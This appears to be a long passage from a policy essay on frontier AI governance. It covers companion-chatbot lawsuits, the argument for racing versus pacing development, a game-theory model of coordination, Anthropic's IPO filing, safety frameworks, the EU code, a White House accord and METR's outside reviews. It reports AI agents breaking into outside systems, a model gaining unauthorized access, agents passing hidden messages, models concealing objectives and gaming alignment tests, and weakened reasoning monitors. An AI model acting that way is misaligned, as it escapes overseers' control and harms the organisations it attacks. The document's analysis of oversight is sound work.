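Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots with invented personalities, is a good test of how much the four-step argument covers. In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one of its characters. His mother sued that October, and other families later sued too. In late 2025 the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

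The case against Character.AI depends very little on its models being especially capable. The families complained about characters that posed as lovers or therapists, features that kept children talking and poor protection for users in distress. A developer could have built such a service on a model well below the frontier, and a law covering only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would not apply to it.

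So the first step is false if "gravest" means the harms that have already hurt the most people. Its defenders mean harms that could kill thousands or that nobody could reverse, and the Character.AI case doesn't refute that claim. But it does show that AI policy can't consist only of scrutinising frontier developers. The idea behind the third step, that responsibility should fall on whoever can change the thing causing the harm, still applies. Here that was the company that designed the characters and decided who could use them, whatever model it used.

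Frontier developers also sell ordinary products. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive over ChatGPT in June 2026, alleging that the company marketed the chatbot to children while hiding serious risks (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November, at least eight states had sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults, the Associated Press reports. OpenAI is also the defendant in California's case, but for a different reason. ChatGPT can hurt many people because many people use it, and that would be true even if a competitor had a better model.

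### Whether catastrophe crowds out everything else

A related complaint is that fear of catastrophe takes attention away from other harms. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (2026), Sinha writes that safety concerns "completely hijacked" public and policy debate in September 2026. He attributes this to the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's public resignation, and says something similar has happened about once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a broader complaint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a scandal that a 1990s dream of superintelligence still shapes debate about AI.

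There is good evidence that researchers neglect some present harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for terms related to different risks. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, only ten dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. They found only two papers on addiction to AI, and none on people losing skills because they rely on it.

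The same data are evidence against blaming the neglect on a focus on catastrophe. More papers addressed false information and discrimination than malicious uses such as cyberattacks and weapons. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest instead that the neglect arises because companies work on what the law requires and what makes their products attractive, while researchers prefer problems that are easy to measure. A company also has little reason to study whether its customers use its product too much. A keyword search will miss some papers, but probably not enough to change such a lopsided result.

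Legislators' time is harder to measure than research papers, but there are signs that governments can also do both. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over its chatbot, while one state brought the suit over the break-in. In autumn 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, on large frontier developers, and two weeks later SB 243, on companion chatbots. The complaint may apply more to newspapers and conferences than to states. It could also apply to Congress, where a crowded calendar might leave time for only one AI bill, though nobody can observe which other bill would have passed instead.

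### Resilience first

Another group of critics takes advanced AI very seriously but would direct much of the effort elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by two questions: whether AI could transform society, and whether obstacles outside the technology will slow its effects. They answer yes to both, because they expect people and organizations to change more slowly than AI's capabilities improve, and they think this will determine how quickly AI affects society. Many AI chief executives, they say, answer yes to the first and no to the second, and so expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles.

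They therefore favor many kinds of defense against risk, of which making the models themselves behave well is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected kind and want it to become central. Resilience could include patching software faster, keeping working backups and detecting disease outbreaks early.

Such defenses have a big advantage over the four-step argument because they work no matter who built the model. A patched server is safer from OpenAI's agents, a downloaded Chinese model and a human hacker. The defenses also don't require anyone to trust a developer's account of its own tests. In the Hugging Face case, the agents got in partly by using credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, which ordinary security work could have removed.

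But resilience depends on the frontier developers more than this suggests. Hospitals and software companies can't prepare for a capability they have never heard of, and the developers learn of it first. Under Mehta's proposal, developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to groups of experts who had already agreed how to respond. Neither of the two US agencies he would put in charge can currently require such reports.

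Slow institutions can also make things worse. If a model can find thousands of flaws in weeks and organizations need months to fix them, the delay helps attackers. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that governments should therefore invest in faster repairs, and they would be right about software. The equivalent is less clear for a new pathogen, where vaccines take months to make, or for a system that people could no longer shut down. The case for stopping problems inside the companies where they start grows stronger the more likely such dangers are and the faster AI improves compared with the institutions that have to cope with it.

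## The argument for building what one warns about

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). His company also spends almost $10 billion a quarter on computing power, much of it to make AI more capable. The argument for doing both is roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever any one company does, and that how dangerous it is will depend on who builds it and how. On this view, only companies at the frontier can do the most useful safety research or get governments to listen, so a careful company should compete there rather than leave the frontier to careless ones.

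Amodei gives his fullest version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. Each premise has some merit, but the conclusion holds only if all of them are true and the careful company does not speed up the other developers.

### Whether someone else would build it

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," mainly because authoritarian states would then build it first. The claim of infeasibility is hard to dispute if it means only that one company cannot stop development alone. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its customers would move to OpenAI and Google. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, but the race began anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

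This argument leaves largely open what the companies could do together. Each may continue because it correctly expects the others to, even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Only a few companies can afford frontier training, and the chips they need are easy to count, so a joint slowdown is at least imaginable. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable," but by September he was proposing to slow it.

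The premise also leaves out timing. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a company that makes powerful AI arrive a year sooner does harm even if someone else would have built it eventually.

### Whether it matters who builds it

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing and whether they will hold it back, rather than being fixed in advance. The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, since OpenAI made several decisions beforehand that a more careful company might have made differently.

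It is harder to show that any particular company is the careful one. Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, had considered Anthropic more cautious than OpenAI. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly," according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. This is one person's judgment, but few people have worked on pretraining at both companies.

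In January, Amodei named AI companies as a source of risk, just after authoritarian governments. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his reasons, which also apply to Anthropic and include the companies' control of large data centers and their daily contact with millions of users.

### Whether safety research needs a place at the frontier

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), compares alignment research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any great extent, so researchers couldn't learn much about preventing either. Today's models can, and he calls them a "gold mine of insight."

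This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for building them. METR produced the best outside account of the Hugging Face break-in without training a frontier model. Outsiders do have less freedom, because developers decide what they may see, and testing a new way of training a large model takes a great deal of compute. But the more access outsiders get, the less this premise supports founding another developer.

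The other supposed benefit is influence over other companies. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top," in which responsible practices at one company attract staff and customers until competitors copy them. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in it. Amodei has a stake in this claim, but one recent case is consistent with it. When he promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI said he would commit to similar oversight. But Altman was under heavy pressure after the break-in and might have done so anyway.

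Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for competing to be first, because a company could stay six months behind the leader, study models nearly as capable and still set an example.

### Whether another competitor speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field." A new developer buys chips, hires researchers, shows investors what is possible and gives its competitors a reason to release sooner.

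Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20% without the new company. Its good practices, and the imitation they inspire, cut this by a quarter, to 15%. But its presence also shortens the time for safety research, which raises the risk by a third, back to 20%, so the company leaves the overall risk unchanged. Nobody can measure either effect well enough to know which is larger.

The industry's history is worrying because concern about the existing leaders has repeatedly produced new competitors. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he feared Google's lead. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 after disagreements about safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023 as a rival to OpenAI.

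Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also wants the law to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's stock-market filing that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

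### A race between two companies

A simple game shows why a company might sincerely want to slow down but not do it alone. Companies A and B each choose to pace themselves or to race. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first. The payoffs cover everything the companies care about, including profit and influence.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

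If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B, so both race and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both paced. If A alone paces, it drops from 1 to 0 while B rises from 1 to 4, and powerful AI arrives about as soon as before.

Anthropic made this argument in June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, a post by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote that a pause by one company would only change who leads, and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous," as Quartz reported. They wanted several leading developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

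Under these payoffs, racing gains a company 1 point whatever the other does, so such an arrangement has to make the expected penalty, which is the chance of catching a cheat multiplied by the size of the penalty, more than 1. The penalty has to exceed 4 if inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, but only 1.25 if they catch 80%. Good inspection can therefore replace very large fines, which helps explain why Amodei puts outside evaluators first in his plan.

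Companies can't easily write this agreement themselves, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk violating antitrust law. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, encountered the same problem. Under its scheme, a developer that found dangerous capabilities in a model would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The paper described versions ranging from voluntary pauses to a legal requirement. A law avoids the antitrust problem and binds companies that would not have signed an agreement.

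Repeated interaction can sustain pacing even without a law. Suppose the companies play many rounds, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while a company that keeps pacing gets 3 each time. Pacing is then the better choice if a company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But if AI can speed up its own development, the winner of one round might win all the later ones, and the threat of losing future cooperation would do little to deter cheating.

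The table also leaves out the catastrophe that the companies warn about. Suppose that if either company races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both with −10. Racing against a rival that paces is now worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 from pacing. Racing is still better against a rival that races, at −0.1 compared with −1. Each company would therefore pace if it had good reason to believe that the other would. Executives who believe in a 10% chance of disaster should be easier to bring into an agreement than the original game suggests.

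### A third company outside the agreement

Now suppose A and B agree to pace but company C races. If C catches up, A and B each get 0 instead of the 1 they would have gotten by racing. A law that covered only A and B would then leave them worse off than no law, so they would have good reason to oppose it or demand that it cover C.

The agreement can survive if C is far enough behind. Let r be the chance that C catches up during the slowdown. A and B then expect 3 × (1 − r) each, which is more than 1 if r is below two thirds. With these payoffs, they should accept quite a large risk from an outsider.

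The risk of losing the lead depends on how long the slowdown lasts. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, so American companies could slow down for six weeks with little danger of being overtaken. A two-year slowdown would be much riskier, unless China joined or lacked the chips to catch up. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek agreements with China while keeping its export controls on chips. Companies behind the leaders also learn from the leaders' published methods and their models' outputs, so they might slow down a little too.

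### The September call

The June post and a statement in late July both asked only for the option of a slowdown. More than 1,000 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, signed the statement. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that many signatories wanted the companies to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party, but didn't want a pause.

Amodei went further on September 12, four days after Coxon announced his resignation. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. His first reason was that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with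 a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which he says needn't happen strictly in order:

- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. The evaluators may publish their findings without its editorial control, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.
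- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting with those in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

He defines pacing as taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not as halting training. Anthropic would take only the first step alone, and that step doesn't directly slow anything down.

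Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to say more soon about outside oversight. Neither named a model his company would delay. In the game's terms, both said they preferred a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1, as every player does.

President Trump was less enthusiastic. He blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears of things that "won't happen," and said that whoever wins AI wins, though he allowed that "we could put guardrails." His objection is the first premise of the developers' own argument, that slowing down looks foolish if the technology is coming anyway and the leader takes everything. Companies that have spent years telling governments they must beat China should have expected this response.

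Critics had already found the June proposal vague. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that Anthropic offered few specifics beyond a loose comparison with treaties on nuclear missiles. The comparison is also awkward because, as Anthropic itself said, training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

### What has happened since

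Anthropic has slowed down a little on its own. It moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights from theft. It is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, and moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

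Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair, since if models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR found, six weeks of progress lengthens the tasks they can complete by about 30%. But outsiders can't easily check what Anthropic would have done otherwise, or whether it will make up the time later.

Anthropic's other new rule is much weaker. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a similar legal limit with a wait of perhaps nine months, about twenty times as long. Amodei describes the 14 days as an experimental first step.

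Amodei also wants Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the whole industry. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that these proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. The day before he published them, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. Amodei has made some progress on oversight, since the White House accord recommended steps similar to his first one across the industry, but there is much less sign of progress on limiting the speed of AI development.

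### How to read the warnings

A company that warns about its own product may mean it, or it may be advertising, protecting itself from lawsuits or trying to hold back competitors. It can have all of these motives at once, but they lead to different behavior, especially when a warning starts to hurt its business.

The evidence for sincerity is strong. Amodei was publishing research on AI's dangers in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, supported Coxon's resignation post and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Coxon left two months before Anthropic's shares began trading, which would be strange timing if he thought the danger was a sales pitch. This is evidence that some people at these companies believe what they say, but not that they are right. It is also uncomfortable for the companies, because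 Coxon was as sincere as Amodei and concluded that the work was reckless.

Marketing explains part of the pattern too. Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety, and buyers who hear that a product is dangerously powerful also learn that it is powerful. The State of AI argues that for five years Anthropic gave up little by talking about existential risk, because the subject set the company apart. But marketing doesn't explain why a company would delay its next model, or admit that its models have become better at concealing their objectives.

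The competitive reading is that slowdowns and safety rules suit a company that is falling behind, or one that can afford the rules better than its rivals. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering." The timing of the September call gives this reading some support, since by Mowshowitz's account Anthropic had a poor third quarter relative to OpenAI. But Anthropic had already asked for the option of a slowdown in June, when its revenue was growing much faster than OpenAI's. A company motivated only by competition would also want the rules to bind its rivals first, and Anthropic has begun with itself. However, under competitive pressure it dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous.

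### The prospectus

Anthropic's best-known warning, the line about existential risks in its stock-market filing of October 26, is probably its least informative one, because lawyers would probably have included it whatever Amodei believed. US securities law makes a company liable for leaving important risks out of such a document, and exaggerating a risk is much safer than omitting it.

The length of a company's warnings is not much of a guide to how dangerous its technology is. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But the filing of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that is not considered a catastrophic risk, has 50,400.

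Anthropic says its models write a growing share of its code and do more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also says a serious accident at any frontier company could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to want safer competitors, so its self-interest partly agrees with its public position.

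Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger because it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. If the warnings were mainly meant to excite investors, one would expect them to be stronger in the filing than in Amodei's essays. Investors weren't put off. The shares sold at $83 and closed their first day 17% higher, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026).

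The filing also sets out who could make Anthropic act on its warnings. Anthropic must weigh profit against its public purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over that balance. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders, with the employees' support, to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board.

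OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out. At Anthropic, founders and employees who disagreed with the trust would have a formal way to win.

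The delayed model may be a better test than anything in the filing. Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait beyond January if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. If a competitor releases a stronger model in the meantime and Anthropic still waits, it will lose customers while it has new shareholders to answer to, and its decision to wait will be hard to explain as marketing or legal caution.

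## How developers' knowledge and safety rules become public policy

Governments that want to regulate frontier AI have to get much of their information from the companies developing it, which know far more about their own business than regulators do. Economists call this an information asymmetry. Most industries have this problem, but it is worse in AI because so much of the risk arises inside a company before it releases anything. Officials have often coped by turning what the companies already do, or have offered to do, into policy.

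### What developers know

Outsiders tend to learn about unreleased models, test results, incidents and training methods late, if at all. Some examples from 2026:

- Anthropic's most capable model in mid-July was an internal one. The public knows it only as "Model 2," from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out a month later.
- OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI had defined that level itself, and it decided to give only trusted testers the strongest capabilities at first.
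- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems in January. Anthropic found out in August.
- Developers often read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, to see whether it is planning something it shouldn't. This works less well if training has rewarded reasoning that merely looks good. Anthropic's August report disclosed that it had put this kind of pressure on its models' reasoning "quite a lot," as Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, puts it. Someone who had only the finished model would have had trouble finding this out.

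The January case also shows how much developers can miss. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three break-ins. It came across a fourth only while collecting transcripts for METR, then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. No outsider could have run that search, but without an outside reviewer Anthropic might have taken longer to find the fourth break-in. Anthropic also discovered an eleven-month gap in the automated filters that help stop people from using its models for chemical and biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). A law that requires companies to report the incidents they know about will therefore leave many unreported unless it also requires companies to search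 for them.

Regulators need this sort of knowledge to write rules. A legislator who wanted to make AI testing safer in the spring of 2026 would probably have required companies to disconnect their test environments from the internet. Most legislators would not have thought to stop agents from leaving each other messages, because OpenAI's staff were only beginning to notice that agents did this.

Regulators also need developers' knowledge to check whether a company is following the rules. Suppose a law requires a developer to publish three safety tests, and a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance that it passes all three is 12.5%. But if the developer can run ten tests and publish any three, there is about a 95% chance that it will have at least three passes to choose from. The published results look the same in both cases, so the regulator has to know which other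 tests the company ran.

### From company promises to international commitments

In July 2023, seven companies made commitments at the White House that included having outside experts test their models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting their model weights from theft. Some already used outside testers, as OpenAI had for GPT-4 earlier that year. In October, Biden's executive order turned part of these commitments into a short-lived legal duty.

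It is hard to say how well the companies kept their promises. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the public behavior of sixteen companies that had signed by then. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was about 53%, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. Some of those eleven may have had good security that they didn't describe publicly, but no one relying on public information could tell.

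Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and METR, then called ARC Evals, described the general approach the same month. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These frameworks rely on if-then commitments. A developer names a dangerous capability, such as giving someone with basic training real help in making a biological weapon, and tests for that capability as its models improve. If a model has it, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further, and in the strictest versions must stop if it can't.

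Governments soon adopted the idea. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework by February 2025. Each framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. At least eight of the sixteen had published something by around the deadline. States such as California have since required large developers to publish frameworks.

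Governments worried about AI would probably have asked for safety testing anyway, but developers and METR came up with the format in which each company chooses its own thresholds, and that format has lasted through several rounds of policy. Later summits have favoured industry even more. The declaration from the 2026 summit in New Delhi stressed "industry-led voluntary measures," as MeriTalk reported, which suited the Trump administration.

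### The EU's code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to turning company frameworks into law. The drafting process had nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, and Markus Anderljung, who had helped introduce the term "frontier AI." Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave developers better access than everyone else.

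The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline in the AI Act. The biggest argument was over which risks companies had to assess. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination. The March draft moved it to an optional list, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. In the final version, every signatory with a model that poses systemic risk has to assess four dangers:

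- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Signatories must also follow a set process for identifying other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so the critics regained part of what they had lost.

The chairs also cut the number of safety commitments from sixteen in March to ten in July, partly by merging them. They kept a requirement for outside evaluation, but a company can skip it if its model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or if it looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. Industry and the US government had both lobbied for a lighter code, and the text moved partly in their direction. The drafts don't show how much of that was due to the lobbying, and some of the chairs may simply have wanted a shorter document.

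Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral were among more than two dozen early signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and objected to the rest, especially on copyright. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the initial list.

The Commission enforces the Act, whose duties CGTN (2026) contrasts with America's voluntary approach. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of $40 billion, roughly OpenAI's annualized revenue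 in August, is $1.2 billion.

The code also gives the Commission information it would otherwise lack. Signatories send it a report on each covered model's risks by the time they put the model on the market. They must also report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the type of incident. The deadline is two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

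### How companies have weakened their own rules

A weakness of voluntary frameworks is that the company that wrote one can rewrite it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. ARI is an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but there are well-documented examples at all three companies.

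In February 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy dropped the company's unilateral promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping model training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei has since defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

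OpenAI revised its safety framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In early 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that also had a high degree of autonomy, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

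Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety documentation it normally published with its models. It described the release as experimental and published the documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

The companies have a reasonable case for flexibility, because the early thresholds were guesses made when the science was very young, and some proved hard to measure. That is a good reason to change a threshold, but not to drop a promise to stop. Such a promise matters most when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company racing its rivals is most likely to abandon it.

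Making frameworks compulsory can also weaken them. Mowshowitz cites criticism that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this document on the same grounds of flexibility. If a law punishes a company for breaking its published framework but lets the company decide what to put in it, its lawyers will advise it to promise less. To avoid this, a legislature has to set some minimum content itself.

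### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump signed with six companies on September 29, 2026 covers much of the same ground. Besides Amodei, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

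1. Controls inside the company monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

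The first layer is clearly a response to the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at other companies. The fourth might have helped at OpenAI. Basu cites a New York Times report that executives there had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. People inside the company had the relevant knowledge, but it didn't change what the leadership did.

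The accord creates no legal requirements and has no penalties, though it leaves open making the measures law later. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The White House announced deadlines on December 3, Reuters reported. Each company is to set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies had four weeks to hire auditors, who will start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will probably have a large say in the result.

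The companies may struggle to find suitable auditors. ARI argues that no independent private market for auditing exists yet and that the government should do the work first. Anthropic already has arrangements with METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The other companies may well approach the same few organizations.

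### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's claims about risk several times, and its reviews give some idea of what an outside auditor could do. In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models to low, from "very low" in its previous report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

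Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." They also weren't confident that the assessment's methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and reading them made them think less of Anthropic's monitoring.

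The agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, the argument that it is low weakens with each new model, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they accepted much of the evidence without verifying it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or cut any part of the review, but it made no cuts, and METR says the conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's checks.

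METR was harsher about an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Anthropic based this partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) criticized in May for its small sample and crude questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

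METR reviewed the August report's section on the same risk in November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had changed its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. Because Anthropic sets the threshold and decides when a model has crossed it, METR can disagree publicly but can't overrule the company.

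Access has improved since the October review. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic had heavily cut the November assessment of its research speed-up, though METR had the right to tell readers about the cuts and whether METR's findings depended on what was cut.

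Some critics think METR is the wrong body for this job. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. He adds that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. METR's published criticisms are good evidence that it reaches its own conclusions. But Gyges is right about authority, and Amodei's comparison with supervisors embedded in banks is misleading because a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

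A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows exactly what an auditor should check. An auditor can certify that a company followed a procedure without knowing whether the procedure keeps anyone safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them. Cotra therefore thinks that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing", and that companies should first make more of their evidence public.

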